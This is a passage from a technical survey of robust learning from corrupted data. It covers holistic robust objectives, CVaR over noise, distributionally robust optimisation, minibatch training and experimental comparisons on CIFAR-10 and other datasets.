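where P̂ₙ is the empirical distribution of the observed points. Here Q stands for the clean sample before the damage, and P′ for the clean distribution that it came from. With r = 0 the objective is the earlier one, (1−α) · CVaR + αM.

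Lemma 3.5 of Bennouna and Van Parys splits the calculation into two steps. For a given model, we first find the distribution in the LP_N ball with the highest mean loss, by moving the αn lowest inflated losses to M. We then apply the Kullback–Leibler radius to that distribution alone. No other distribution in the ball is a better starting point for the second step, because this one also has the highest probability of a loss above t for every threshold t, and the result of the second step never falls when losses rise.

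The second step requires only a search over one number. The worst case is

minimum over η ≥ M of { η − e^(−r) · G(η) },

where G(η) is the geometric mean of η minus the loss, over the distribution from the first step. In the five-point example with α = 0.2, that distribution has losses 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 3, each with probability one fifth, and its mean is 1.18. With r = 0.1 the best η is about 4.29 and the worst case rises to 1.66. The adversary has raised the probability of the loss of 3 from 20% to 41% and lowered the others.

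For a small r, the increase is roughly √(2r · variance of the loss). If 1,000 points had the same five losses in equal proportions, r = 0.003 would make e^(−rn) equal to 0.05, and the worst case would be about 1.25 instead of 1.18. Keeping e^(−rn) fixed requires r to be proportional to 1/n, so the increase falls as 1/√n, like the allowance from Hoeffding's inequality. But the increase depends on the variance of the loss rather than on M alone, so it can be much smaller.

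### What the guarantee requires

Theorem 3.1 of Bennouna and Van Parys covers adaptive corruption. If the actual noise stays strictly inside the noise set and the actual fraction of replaced points is less than α, the probability that the holistic robust objective is below the expected clean loss for at least one model is at most exp(−rn + C), where C doesn't depend on n or on the set of models. The guarantee therefore covers whichever model training selects. Bennouna and colleagues emphasise this advantage for neural networks, which often have far more parameters than data points.

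The noise set and the budget have slack because the proof needs to blur the clean sample slightly. If the clean distribution is continuous, every point has probability zero under it, so the divergence between any sample and the clean distribution is infinite. The proof instead shows that, with high probability, some distribution within Lévy–Prokhorov distance ρ of the clean sample has a divergence of at most r from the clean distribution. The blur then counts as a little extra noise and a little extra replacement.

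This argument also gives a version for finite samples. If we enlarge the noise set by a ball of radius ρ and raise the budget from α to α + ρ, the failure probability is at most

exp(−rn + m · ln(4/ρ)),

where m is the number of balls of radius ρ needed to cover the set of possible data points. The proof covers the set of possible distributions with small balls instead of covering the set of models, so the complexity of the data takes the place of the complexity of the model.

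Suppose the data points lie in a unit square. With ρ = 0.1, an 8 × 8 grid of balls covers the square, and m · ln(4/ρ) is 64 × 3.69 = 236. For a failure probability of 5%, rn has to be at least 239, so 10,000 points require r to be about 0.024. That radius is tolerable, but the budget also rises by ten percentage points, which can add nearly 0.1M to the worst case. With ρ = 0.01, the budget rises by only one point, but a square grid needs 5,041 balls and m · ln(4/ρ) is about 30,200. With 10,000 points, r would have to be about 3. A radius of r lets the adversary move at least 1 − e^(−r) of the probability to the maximum loss, or 95% when r = 3. Reducing r to 0.024 would take about 1.3 million points.

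The finite-sample bound is useless for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each ranges from 0 to 1 and a ball lets each move by 0.1, covering the set takes 5^3072 balls, a number with more than 2,100 digits, and rn would have to be larger still. Real images fill only a small part of that set, but even a 20-dimensional cube takes about 95 trillion balls. Choosing ρ = 0.5 reduces m to 1, but it lets every value move by half its range and adds 50 percentage points to the budget.

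The constant C in the asymptotic theorem includes a term of this size. The theorem holds for images, but its bound is informative only at sample sizes that no one will ever reach. On CIFAR-10, Bennouna and colleagues used values of r up to 0.25, for which rn is at most a few thousand. If such values help in practice, the reason must be something other than this bound.

Bennouna and Van Parys also prove that if a rule's failure probability falls at least as fast as e^(−rn) for every clean distribution and every permitted adversary, then its prediction is never below the holistic robust objective. The proof assumes that a rule predicts less than this objective for some model and dataset, and then constructs a clean distribution under which the model's expected loss is higher than the prediction. Under this distribution, the probability of drawing clean samples that the adversary can turn into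 that dataset falls more slowly than e^(−rn), so the rule's failure probability also falls too slowly. Like their earlier result, this one applies to rules built without knowledge of the clean distribution.

### Damage before the sample is drawn

For oblivious corruption, Bennouna and Van Parys reverse the order of the two steps in the ambiguity set. The set then contains every P′ for which some Q′ satisfies both KL(P̂ₙ ‖ Q′) ≤ r and LP_N(Q′, P′) ≤ α.

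The result depends on whether replacement or the allowance for sampling error comes first. In the five-point example with α = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the oblivious version gives 1.41 and the adaptive version gives 1.66. In the adaptive version, replacement first puts 20% of the probability at the maximum loss, and the allowance for sampling error then increases that share. In the oblivious version, the allowance comes first, and replacement then adds a fixed share of 20%.

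The known guarantee for the oblivious version is weaker. Theorem 3.7 bounds the failure probability by exp(−rn + o(n)), where o(n) is an unspecified term that grows more slowly than n, so the bound can't be computed for any particular sample size. It also holds for each model separately, not for all of them at once. (When comparing the two theorems, Bennouna and Van Parys mistakenly describe the adaptive guarantee as the one that holds separately for each model.) Adding up the failure probabilities extends the bound to a finite set of models, but for infinite sets the learner again needs a grid.

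A learner can get the stronger guarantee under oblivious corruption by treating it as adaptive corruption with a larger budget, because the number of replaced points is seldom far above its mean. If each point is replaced with probability 5%, then with probability about 97% at most nine points are replaced in a sample of 100, and at most 540 in a sample of 10,000. With 10,000 points, the learner can use the adaptive objective with a budget slightly above 5.4%, which adds 3 percentage points to the failure probability. With 100 points, the budget has to be above 9%, nearly twice the corruption rate.

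## Random noise compared with worst-case noise

The inflated loss assumes the worst shift at every point, so it overestimates the loss under random noise. The size of the overestimate depends mainly on the number of inputs and on whether the noise is related to the data.

### Random shifts in many dimensions

Suppose noise shifts the d inputs of a linear model by a vector u of length ε in a uniformly random direction. The prediction changes by θ·u, which is at most ε‖θ‖. To find its typical size, choose axes so that the first one points along θ. Then θ·u = ‖θ‖u₁, where u₁ is the first coordinate of u. The squares of the d coordinates add up to ε², and by symmetry they all have the same mean, so the mean of u₁² is ε²/d. The root-mean-square change in the prediction is therefore

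ε‖θ‖/√d.

In the earlier example with θ = (3, 4) and ε = 0.2, the worst change is 1 and the typical one is 0.71, so the worst case is only slightly pessimistic. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with the same ε‖θ‖ = 1 the worst change is still 1 but the typical change is only 0.018. If the model's error was 1 before the shift, the worst-case shift raises the squared loss to 4, while a random shift raises it to 1.0003 on average. The chance that a random shift has at least a tenth of the worst-case effect is below one in a million.

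The ratio of the worst change to the typical one is different if noise moves each input independently and uniformly by up to ε. If all the weights in θ have the same size, the ratio is √(3d), or 96 for a CIFAR-10 image. If one input has nearly all the weight, the ratio is only about √3, because the other inputs hardly matter.

A similar result holds for classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that a shift in a random direction must be √d times as long as the shortest shift that would change a linear classifier's decision, up to constant factors, to have the same effect. They extend this to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary bends only slightly. In a numerical example with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) puts the ratio at 15 or more. That is below √2,500 = 50, mainly because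 the paper's measure allows only 1% of random shifts to change the decision.

Noise that is only partly random can do much more harm than fully random noise. Fawzi and colleagues also consider shifts in the worst direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. The shift needed to change the classifier's decision is then about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one that would change it in the full d-dimensional space. If m is 1% of d, it is only ten times as long.

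### Noise that is related to the data

The inflated loss is a valid bound for any noise distribution within the noise set, even if the noise depends on the clean data, as gain errors in cheap sensors do. If every input reads 2% too high, the shift is 0.02x and the prediction changes by 2%, however many inputs there are. The √d argument doesn't apply because the shift is parallel to x rather than in a random direction.

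Suppose the clean inputs are 2 and −2, equally often, and the target is always twice the input. A sensor reads one unit too close to zero, so the training inputs are 1 and −1, with targets of 4 and −4. ERM with squared loss gives a slope of 4, which has a training loss of 0 but a loss of 16 on the clean data. With noise of up to one unit, this model's inflated loss is also 16, so the bound holds. Averaging the loss over noise distributed uniformly between −1 and 1 would instead predict a loss of 5.3, which is far too low.

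The bound is of little use for choosing a model here, though, because every slope from 0 to 4, including the correct slope of 2, has an inflated loss of 16.

### Independent noise with mean zero

If the noise averages to zero at every clean point and the loss is convex in the data, as squared and absolute loss are for a linear model, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss after noise is at least the loss at the clean point. The expected loss under the observed distribution is therefore an upper bound on the expected loss under the clean one, without any inflation. For squared loss and independent noise of variance σ² in each input, the two expected losses differ by exactly σ²‖θ‖².

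To see what this does to training, keep the clean inputs of 2 and −2 but let the noise add 1 or −1 with equal probability. The observed inputs are then 1 and 3 with a target of 4, and −1 and −3 with a target of −4. For a very large sample, four methods give these results:

| Method | Slope | Predicted loss | Loss on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.60 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| Averaging over the noise | 1.33 | 5.33 | 1.78 |
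| Adversarial training | 1.33 | 8.89 | 1.78 |
| Subtracting σ²‖θ‖² from the loss | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

ERM selects too small a slope, because noise in the inputs weakens their apparent relationship with the target. Adversarial training shrinks the slope further and produces a worse model than ERM. Its predicted loss is safe but much too high, at 8.89 for a model whose true loss is 1.78. Subtracting the penalty that the noise added recovers the correct slope, but this requires knowing the noise variance.

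If the model's future inputs were noisy too, the slope of 1.6 would be best, because it minimises the expected loss on noisy inputs.

### Averaging over the noise

A learner can average the loss over random shifts of each point instead of taking the largest loss nearby. In practice, this means adding fresh random noise to the training inputs at every step. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues trace the idea to work by Holmström and Koistinen in 1992.

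For linear models with squared loss, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, show that averaging over Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each input adds the ridge regression penalty, σ²‖θ‖², to the training loss. A random shift of length ε across d inputs has variance ε²/d in each, so the penalty is ε²‖θ‖²/d. A worst-case shift of the same length increases the squared loss by 2ε‖θ‖ times the size of the existing error, plus ε²‖θ‖², and neither term shrinks as d grows.

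For squared loss, the learner needs only the mean and variance of the noise, but for other losses it needs a distribution from which it can draw shifts. The approach suits a model that trains on clean data and will receive noisy inputs later. If the training inputs are already noisy, it adds more noise to them, which is why the slope in the table falls from 1.6 to 1.33.

### CVaR over the noise at each point

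Robey and colleagues propose a compromise between the average and the maximum, called *probabilistically robust learning*. At each data point, it ignores the worst fraction ρ of the shifts and takes the largest loss among the rest. With 0–1 loss, a point counts as an error only if more than a fraction ρ of the shifts cause a wrong answer.

That value is a quantile, which is hard to optimise, so their algorithm minimises an upper bound on it, the average loss over the fraction ρ of shifts with the highest loss. This average is CVaR at level 1−ρ in the convention used here. The algorithm draws random shifts for each point, adjusts the cut-off t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for a few steps, and then updates the model. Finding the best t is a convex problem even for a neural network, unlike finding the worst shift.

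This CVaR averages over shifts of one data point, whereas the CVaR in the sorted objective averages over data points. Suppose there are four points and four equally likely shifts, with these losses:

| Point | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 | Shift 4 | Mean | Mean of worst two | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
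| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Probabilistically robust learning with ρ = 0.5 takes the mean of the worst two shifts at each point and then averages over all four points, which gives 2.125. The addition model with α = 0.5 takes the maximum at each point and averages the two highest maxima, which gives (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5. Averaging over the noise and then over all points gives 1.5.

The two kinds of CVaR can also be nested. Taking the worst two shifts at each point, and then the worst two points, gives (2 + 4)/2 = 3. This guards against junk in half of the data without assuming that every shift is the worst one. The same substitution works for the replacement model in (1−α) · CVaR + αM. Hanselle and colleagues' framework allows such combinations and separately treats noise in the inputs, noise in the labels and the weighting of the sample. Their training procedure weights losses exponentially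 instead of using CVaR.

When data have many dimensions, a classifier that may ignore a small fraction of random shifts needs much less protection than one that must withstand them all. Robey and colleagues study two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with shifts drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius ε. If the classifier may ignore a fixed fraction ρ of shifts, between 0 and 0.5, the best linear classifier's probabilistically robust error exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error by an amount of order 1/√d. When ρ = 0, the gap doesn't shrink as d grows. With 3,072 inputs and ρ = 0.01, the classifier only has to allow for shifts of about 0.042ε towards the boundary, compared with ε when ρ = 0.

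### Spreading each point over its neighbourhood

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, derive the same CVaR from DRO. They start with the type-∞ Wasserstein ball, whose worst case moves each point to the location within reach where the loss is highest. They then limit or penalise the adversary's departure from spreading each point uniformly over its neighbourhood. If no location can receive more than 1/ρ times its uniform share, the worst case at each point is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of the neighbourhood.

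With ρ = 0.05, the learner's guarantee can hold even if the assumed distribution understates the probability of any shift by a factor of up to 20. But for noisy training data, that distribution must describe where the clean point lies given the observed one, which is not the same as the distribution of the noise. In the example with symmetric noise, an observed input of 1 always came from a clean input of 2, although the noise itself was equally likely to be 1 or −1.

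With an entropy penalty of strength η, the value at each point becomes

η · ln(average of e^(loss/η) over the neighbourhood).

For point A in the table, this value is 1.16 with η = 10, 2.67 with η = 1 and 3.86 with η = 0.1. It approaches the mean of 1 as η grows and the maximum of 4 as η shrinks. The method requires a radius and a value for η, but η can't be read directly as a fraction of shifts.

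Wang and colleagues show that when the radius r is small, and also small compared with η, the entropy penalty amounts to adding r²/(2η) times the variance of the loss's slope in a random direction. For a Euclidean ball, this variance is the squared length of the gradient divided by d + 2, so the added term again shrinks as the number of inputs d grows.

### When the learner knows the noise distribution

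A learner who knows the distribution of the noise can work out which clean distributions would produce the observed data. Suppose a sensor reports whether pollution exceeded a limit, and each report has a 10% chance of being wrong. If 26% of reports are positive, the true share q satisfies 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.26, so q = 20%. A learner who knows only that at most 10% of reports are wrong can't narrow the true share further than 16% to 36%, however many reports there are.

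For a finite sample, the method in *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* keeps every clean distribution whose noisy version is close enough to the observed frequencies. With 10,000 reports and 95% confidence, the allowed distance is 0.027, and the true share is between 16.6% and 23.4%. The interval shrinks towards 20% as the sample grows.

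Estimating the true share takes more reports when the noise is strong. If 45% of reports are wrong, an error in the observed share leads to an error ten times as large in the estimate of the true share, compared with 1.25 times when 10% are wrong. Matching the precision at 10% would take 64 times as many reports.

Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, use the type-1 Wasserstein distance instead of total variation. They maximise a concave utility and prove that, when the noise has mean zero, their worst-case utility is at least as high as that of a method that treats the noisy data as clean. This again follows from Jensen's inequality, because mean-zero noise lowers the average of a concave function. The higher predicted utility, which they call a blessing, means that ignoring the noise makes the prediction more pessimistic than it has to be. It doesn't mean that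 noise improves the decision.

Van Parys (2022), in *Efficient Data-Driven Optimization with Noisy Data*, measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Apart from a small amount of smoothing, the worst-case loss is then the smallest prediction whose failure probability falls like e^(−rn), where r is the radius. The method also works for Gaussian noise, which no bounded noise set contains. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a ball would need a radius of about σ√d to include typical shifts, and longer shifts would have to count against the contamination budget.

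Sensor noise, like privacy-preserving noise, may have a known distribution, because instrument makers often give it in a datasheet. Otherwise a learner can estimate the distribution from repeated measurements, but repeated readings from one sensor don't reveal a constant bias, because they all share it. Finding that bias requires comparing the sensor with a reference instrument.

If the learner can narrow the noise down to a few candidate distributions, it can compute the expected loss under each and use the highest. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach for classifiers. In the earlier example, with a prediction of 20 and a reading of 22, the expected squared loss was 5 if the true value was equally likely to be 21 or 23. If another candidate has the sensor reading low three times out of four, the expected loss under that candidate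 is 7. The learner would use 7, compared with a worst case of 9. In the paper's bounds, the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so considering more of them takes little extra data.

### Experiments with random noise on images

Most experiments train models on clean images and add random noise to the test images. They therefore compare how well methods protect against noise added after training, which is only indirect evidence about learning from noisy data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained 229 models on seven datasets and concluded that adversarial training generally protects better against random noise than methods designed for that purpose.

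That conclusion depends on how they measure protection. They count only the test images that a model classifies correctly without noise, and report how often those stay correct when noise is added. On CIFAR-10, with a standard network called ResNet-18 and noise of up to 0.03 on colour values between 0 and 1, 99.6% of those images stayed correct after adversarial training and 99.1% after training with uniform noise. But the adversarially trained model classified only 83.8% of the clean images correctly, compared with 94.2% for the model trained with uniform noise.

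Multiplying the two figures gives the approximate share of all test images that a model gets right under uniform noise, if we treat every image it got wrong without noise as wrong with noise too:

| Training method | No noise | Noise up to 0.03 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
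| CVaR over the noise | 89.9% | 88.7% | 78.9% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

All the robust methods used a training radius of about 0.03. At that level of test noise, training with uniform noise beats adversarial training by nearly ten percentage points. Adversarial training overtakes it when the test noise is about three times as large, with 81.0% accuracy against 77.5% at 0.1, but even at 0.12 it does no better than training with Gaussian noise. If the test noise is Gaussian as well as larger than expected, adversarial training keeps more of its accuracy, classifying about 77% of images correctly at 0.12, against 66% for the model trained with Gaussian noise.

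Zhang and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that resistance to noise is worthless when the model already gets the clean image wrong. That is a good reason to score such images as zero, but leaving them out of the calculation favours models that make more mistakes on clean images.

Robey and colleagues counted all test images and reached the opposite conclusion. On CIFAR-10, their CVaR method stayed correct under at least 99% of random shifts for 88.6% of images, compared with 82.9% for the best adversarially trained model. The benchmark's figures imply about 83% for its own CVaR model and 89% for simple training with uniform noise. The evidence that CVaR improves on training with uniform noise is therefore mixed. CVaR is also much slower, taking 61 seconds for one pass through the training data, compared with 30 for adversarial training and 3 for uniform noise.

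None of the noise-based methods in the benchmark withstood deliberate attacks. Under a strong combination of attacks, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to zero, while adversarial training kept 46.3%. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a method that resists random noise better than standard adversarial training does but is slightly less accurate under attack.

The results also depend on the model. With ViT-Base, a larger pre-trained network, training with uniform noise gave higher accuracy than adversarial training even at the highest noise level, with about 86% of all images classified correctly compared with 85%.

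## Training with the objective and what experiments found

For a linear model, a learner can often write the inflated loss as a formula and minimize the whole convex objective with a standard solver. Neural networks need stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters in many small steps, each using a small random batch of training points called a *minibatch*.

### One training step

Under the replacement model, one step on a minibatch of B points works as follows:

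1. For each point, search for the shift within the noise set that raises the loss most, usually by projected gradient ascent.
2. Sort the resulting inflated losses.
3. Give weight 0 to the αB lowest, weight 1/B to each of the others, and weight α to a point where the loss is M.
4. Compute the gradient of the weighted loss with respect to θ, holding the shifts and weights fixed, and move θ a small distance in the opposite direction.

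Under addition, the point with loss M drops out and each remaining point has weight 1/((1−α)B). Under partial noise, every point has weight 1/B, but only the αB points with the largest gaps between inflated and ordinary loss are replaced by their shifted versions.

*Danskin's theorem* justifies treating the worst shifts and weights as fixed in step 4, even though they change with θ. It states that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the function being maximised, evaluated at the maximising choice, provided that this choice is unique. The earlier linear model with θ = (3, 4), x = (1, 2), y = 10 and ε = 0.2 illustrates this. The exact inflated loss |θ·x − y| + ε‖θ‖ has gradient (1, 2) + 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, 2.16). Fixing the input at its worst position, (1.12, 2.16), and differentiating the ordinary loss there gives the same vector. With a neural network the match is only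 approximate, because the search may miss the true maximum.

Bennouna and colleagues train the holistic robust objective in this way. When its radius r is positive, sorting no longer gives the weights, so they solve a small convex problem for each minibatch. On CIFAR-10 with the network ResNet-18, one pass through the data took 0.24 minutes with ERM, 2.60 with adversarial training and 2.75 with their method, so almost all of the extra time goes into searching for bad shifts. The size of the convex problem depends on the minibatch and not on the network, so solving it takes a larger share of the time for small networks. On handwritten digits, solving it raised the time from 0.28 to 1.30 minutes. When r = 0, sorting is enough, so the extra time should be negligible.

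The training algorithm uses the largest inflated loss in the minibatch instead of searching all possible images for M. In the five-point example with α = 0.2 and M = 3, this lowers the worst case from 1.18 to (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/5 = 0.78. The lower value no longer covers a lost point unlike any in the sample. Using the largest loss in the minibatch also makes training depend heavily on single examples. In a minibatch of 128 with α = 0.1, the example with the highest loss has a weight of 0.108, about 14 times that of any other.

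### What changes in minibatches

In ERM, the gradient averaged over random minibatches equals the gradient for the full training set, but with the sorted objective it is biased. A minibatch of one point has no lower losses to leave out, so under addition, training on single points is adversarial training. In the five-point example with α = 0.2, the CVaR of the inflated loss is 0.62 on average for single points, 0.67 for pairs and 0.725 for all five points. Taking more steps doesn't remove this bias, but larger minibatches reduce it.

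This is the usual downward bias of a sample CVaR relative to the population value, with the minibatch as the sample. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that the average shortfall is at most of order M/√((1−α)B), and of order 1/B if the quantiles of the loss have no jumps. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) still uses the first bound, which is very loose for small contamination budgets. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and M and αB is a whole number, the average shortfall is exactly αM/(2(B + 1)). With B = 100, that is 0.00025M for α = 0.05 and 0.0047M for α = 0.95, where only the worst 5% of losses count.

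The product αB is often not a whole number. With α = 0.05 and B = 128, it is 6.4. Rounding this down to 6 has little effect, but in a minibatch of 16, rounding down turns 0.8 into 0, so the sorting has no effect. The amount of junk also varies between minibatches. If 5% of a large dataset is junk, nearly half of all minibatches of 128 contain seven or more junk points.

A learner can avoid both the rounding and most of the bias by carrying a single cut-off t from one minibatch to the next and updating it during training. *PERO* (2026), a paper on classifying encrypted network traffic, describes the usual version. Every point in the minibatch with a loss above t gets weight 1/((1−α)B), the others get zero, and t moves gradually towards the α-quantile of the losses. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the gradient is unbiased for a fixed t, but the model changes at every step and t has to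 keep up.

Reducing bias can make gradient estimates noisier. *OrderGrad* (2026) measured this on a one-dimensional problem where the exact gradient of a 20% CVaR is known. Ranking more samples together brought the estimates closer to the right value on average but increased their variance.

### Sampling the hard points more often

In *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, Curi, Levy and colleagues address gradient noise by changing which points enter the minibatch. They study the average loss over a small tail, such as the worst 1% or 10% of losses. With a 1% tail, a random minibatch of 100 contains one point from the tail on average, and the formula multiplies that point's gradient by 100.

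One algorithm for training with CVaR treats training as a game between a learner and a sampler. The sampler keeps a weight for every training point and draws points with higher weights more often, though CVaR caps the probability of drawing any one point. After drawing a point, the sampler raises its weight according to the loss, and raises it more if the point was unlikely to be drawn. The learner takes an ordinary gradient step on the points it receives, so no gradient needs scaling up.

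In one comparison on neural networks, this method reached 85% training accuracy after 7 passes through the data, and ERM reached it after 9. The standard method with a cut-off t never got above 70%. Curi and colleagues also found that the standard method sometimes achieved a low CVaR by predicting nearly equal probabilities for all classes. Such a model is useless as a classifier, but it avoids the large losses that confident mistakes produce. With ten classes, its cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) is about 2.3 at every point.

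*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still uses the algorithm as a baseline, but the problem the algorithm solves barely arises when the contamination budget is small. With α = 0.05, 95 of 100 points contribute to the gradient and the scaling factor is only 1.05.

### Experiments with wrong labels and shifted test images

The main experiments with the objective date from 2023. Bennouna and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of difficulty. They kept a random 25% of the training images, changed 10% of the training labels at random, and shifted the test images by up to 0.1 in Euclidean length in whatever direction gradient search found most harmful. They ran ten trials for each combination and selected every method's settings on held-out training data. The mean error rates were:

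| Method | No damage | Shifted test images | 25% of data, wrong labels | 25% of data, shifted test images | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.4% | 35.4% | 28.8% | 43.9% | 52.2% |
| Adversarial training | 10.6% | 20.2% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 40.6% |
| Total-variation DRO | 9.8% | 40.8% | 25.3% | 43.9% | 50.6% |
| Kullback–Leibler DRO | 9.0% | 38.1% | 28.4% | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Holistic robust training | 9.0% | 18.5% | 25.3% | 33.0% | 36.6% |

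Total-variation DRO is the replacement model without bounded noise, so it sorts ordinary losses. With wrong labels, its error was 3.5 percentage points lower than ERM's. This is surprising, because mislabelled images tend to have high losses and the method gives extra weight to the highest loss in each minibatch. Holistic robust training had the same mean error and the same worst-trial error (27.1%). Inflating the losses therefore did not reduce the error further, and validation may well have selected a noise radius of zero.

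When all three difficulties were present, holistic robust training reduced ERM's error by 15.6 points. Adversarial training alone accounted for 11.6 of them. The other four came from adding the budget α and the allowance r for sampling error, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

The holistic method also had more settings to choose from. Bennouna and colleagues tried 64 combinations of α, r and the noise radius ε for it, but only four settings each for adversarial training and the two simpler forms of DRO. The 64 combinations include all the settings tried for those methods, so the holistic method could only match or beat them on the validation data. They also compared it with adversarial training combined with a specialised defence against bad training data. This defence splits the data into parts, trains a model on each and combines the predictions, which leaves each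 model with very little data when the dataset is already small. The combined method did worse than adversarial training alone in every column, with an error of 45.2% when all three difficulties were present.

In separate tests on wrong labels alone, the share of changed labels ranged from 0% to 25%. A positive α lowered the test loss, and the benefit grew with the share of wrong labels, but too large an α made the model worse. The training objective stayed above the test loss whenever α was roughly equal to the share of wrong labels or larger, even though the algorithm replaces M with a smaller number.

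### Robust overfitting

When a network trains against worst-case shifts for a long time, its loss on shifted test images often starts to rise while its training loss continues to fall. This is called *robust overfitting*. Bennouna and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation that splits the overfitting gap into two parts. Suppose adversarial training on two independent samples gives models A and B. A's average loss on the second sample, with the shifts chosen to maximize A's loss, is on average its adversarial test loss. Choosing the shifts to maximize B's loss instead can only lower A's loss or leave it unchanged, and this difference is the first part of the gap. The second part is the difference between A's loss and B's loss on the second sample when the shifts maximize B's loss, which is the gap that ERM would have on data already shifted in this way.

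The gap for adversarial training is therefore at least as large as the gap for ERM on the shifted data. The theorem assumes that the adversarially trained model also minimises the ordinary loss on its own worst-case data. This holds for convex losses but may hold only approximately for neural networks.

Bennouna and colleagues conclude that adversarial training overfits more than ERM, but the theorem does not prove this because it does not cover ERM on the original data. A linear model with squared loss is a counterexample when the noise set is so large that adversarial training always sets every parameter to zero. The trained model then does not depend on the sample, so its expected overfitting gap is zero, while ERM's is generally positive.

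In an experiment on CIFAR-10, they let each colour value move by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, and trained for 200 passes through the data. The error rates on shifted test images were:

| Method | At the end of training | Best point during training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.9% | 46.8% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Holistic robust training | 49.6% | 47.8% |
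| Adversarial training with early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |

The holistic method reduced overfitting, but stopping adversarial training early gave a final error 2.7 points lower than the holistic method did. Bennouna and colleagues argue that early stopping could be unreliable on smaller datasets, because the error changes quickly around the best stopping point. They set α = 0 in this experiment, so the reduction in overfitting comes from the allowance for sampling error, and the experiment did not test sorting losses.

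### Newer comparisons

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to damaged training data in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*. They replaced 0% to 25% of 1,000 training points with points from a different distribution. In the regression tests, the replacements had five inputs moved by fixed amounts of 0.15 to 0.3, some binary inputs flipped, and targets generated by a different formula. They used Wasserstein DRO, which limits the average shift, so the method involved no sorting and no separate contamination budget.

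With squared loss, the robust method's error on undamaged test data was 0.973 when no training points had been replaced, compared with 1.088 for ERM. With 25% replaced, the errors were 1.217 and 1.290. The robust method's advantage was larger without damage, which suggests that it helped mainly as ordinary regularisation. Classification showed the same pattern. Without damage, the robust method classified 86.8% of standard test points correctly and ERM 77.2%. With 25% of training points replaced, their accuracies were 83.0% and 81.3%. Oddly, ERM improved as the labels got worse, which may mean that it was overfitting badly to begin with.

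Liu, Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the pixels of 10% to 30% of the training images in a set of handwritten digits. They also changed some of these images' labels to similar-looking digits, so the results don't show the effect of noisy pixels alone. Training with the objective raised accuracy on standard test images by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, compared four ways of emphasising high losses when training a language model to behave consistently on different encodings of the same text. The first, top-k CVaR, averaged the two highest losses among eight sampled encodings. The second used CVaR with a cut-off tracked throughout training. The third weighted losses exponentially, and the fourth used weights that rose in proportion to the loss above a cut-off. They adjusted the last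 two so that the weights were as concentrated as in top-k CVaR.

On robustness tests unlike the training data, top-k CVaR was never the best of the four losses. The version with a tracked cut-off had the lowest failure rate, or tied for it, in five of eight tests. Wolf and colleagues trained only one model with each loss, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In a separate test on another model, selecting the worst two encodings made no detectable difference to robustness compared with averaging over all of them, but it needed only three gradient computations per text instead of nine.

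This comparison is only indirect evidence about the sorted objective, because the tail here consists of variants of a single text rather than the worst points in a dataset. The CVaR in probabilistically robust learning is similar, since it is taken over shifts of one point. The comparison does support using a tracked cut-off when the learner has to estimate a small tail from a few samples.

None of these experiments directly tests the partial noise model, because none adds small random shifts to a known fraction of the training inputs while leaving the labels correct. Bennouna and colleagues change training labels and shift test images, Curi and colleagues change how common each class is, and Liu, Jiao and colleagues change targets or labels as well as inputs. The portfolio experiment of Bennouna and Van Parys uses real stock data, in which nobody knows the amount of damage. A direct test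 would only require adding bounded noise to, say, 10% of the images in a standard dataset, training with several values of α, and measuring accuracy on clean images.

### Choosing α and ε

Learners usually choose α and ε by training a model with each setting and comparing the models' ordinary losses on *validation data* kept out of training. Choosing the setting with the lowest training objective would always select α = ε = 0, because enlarging the ambiguity set never lowers the worst-case loss.

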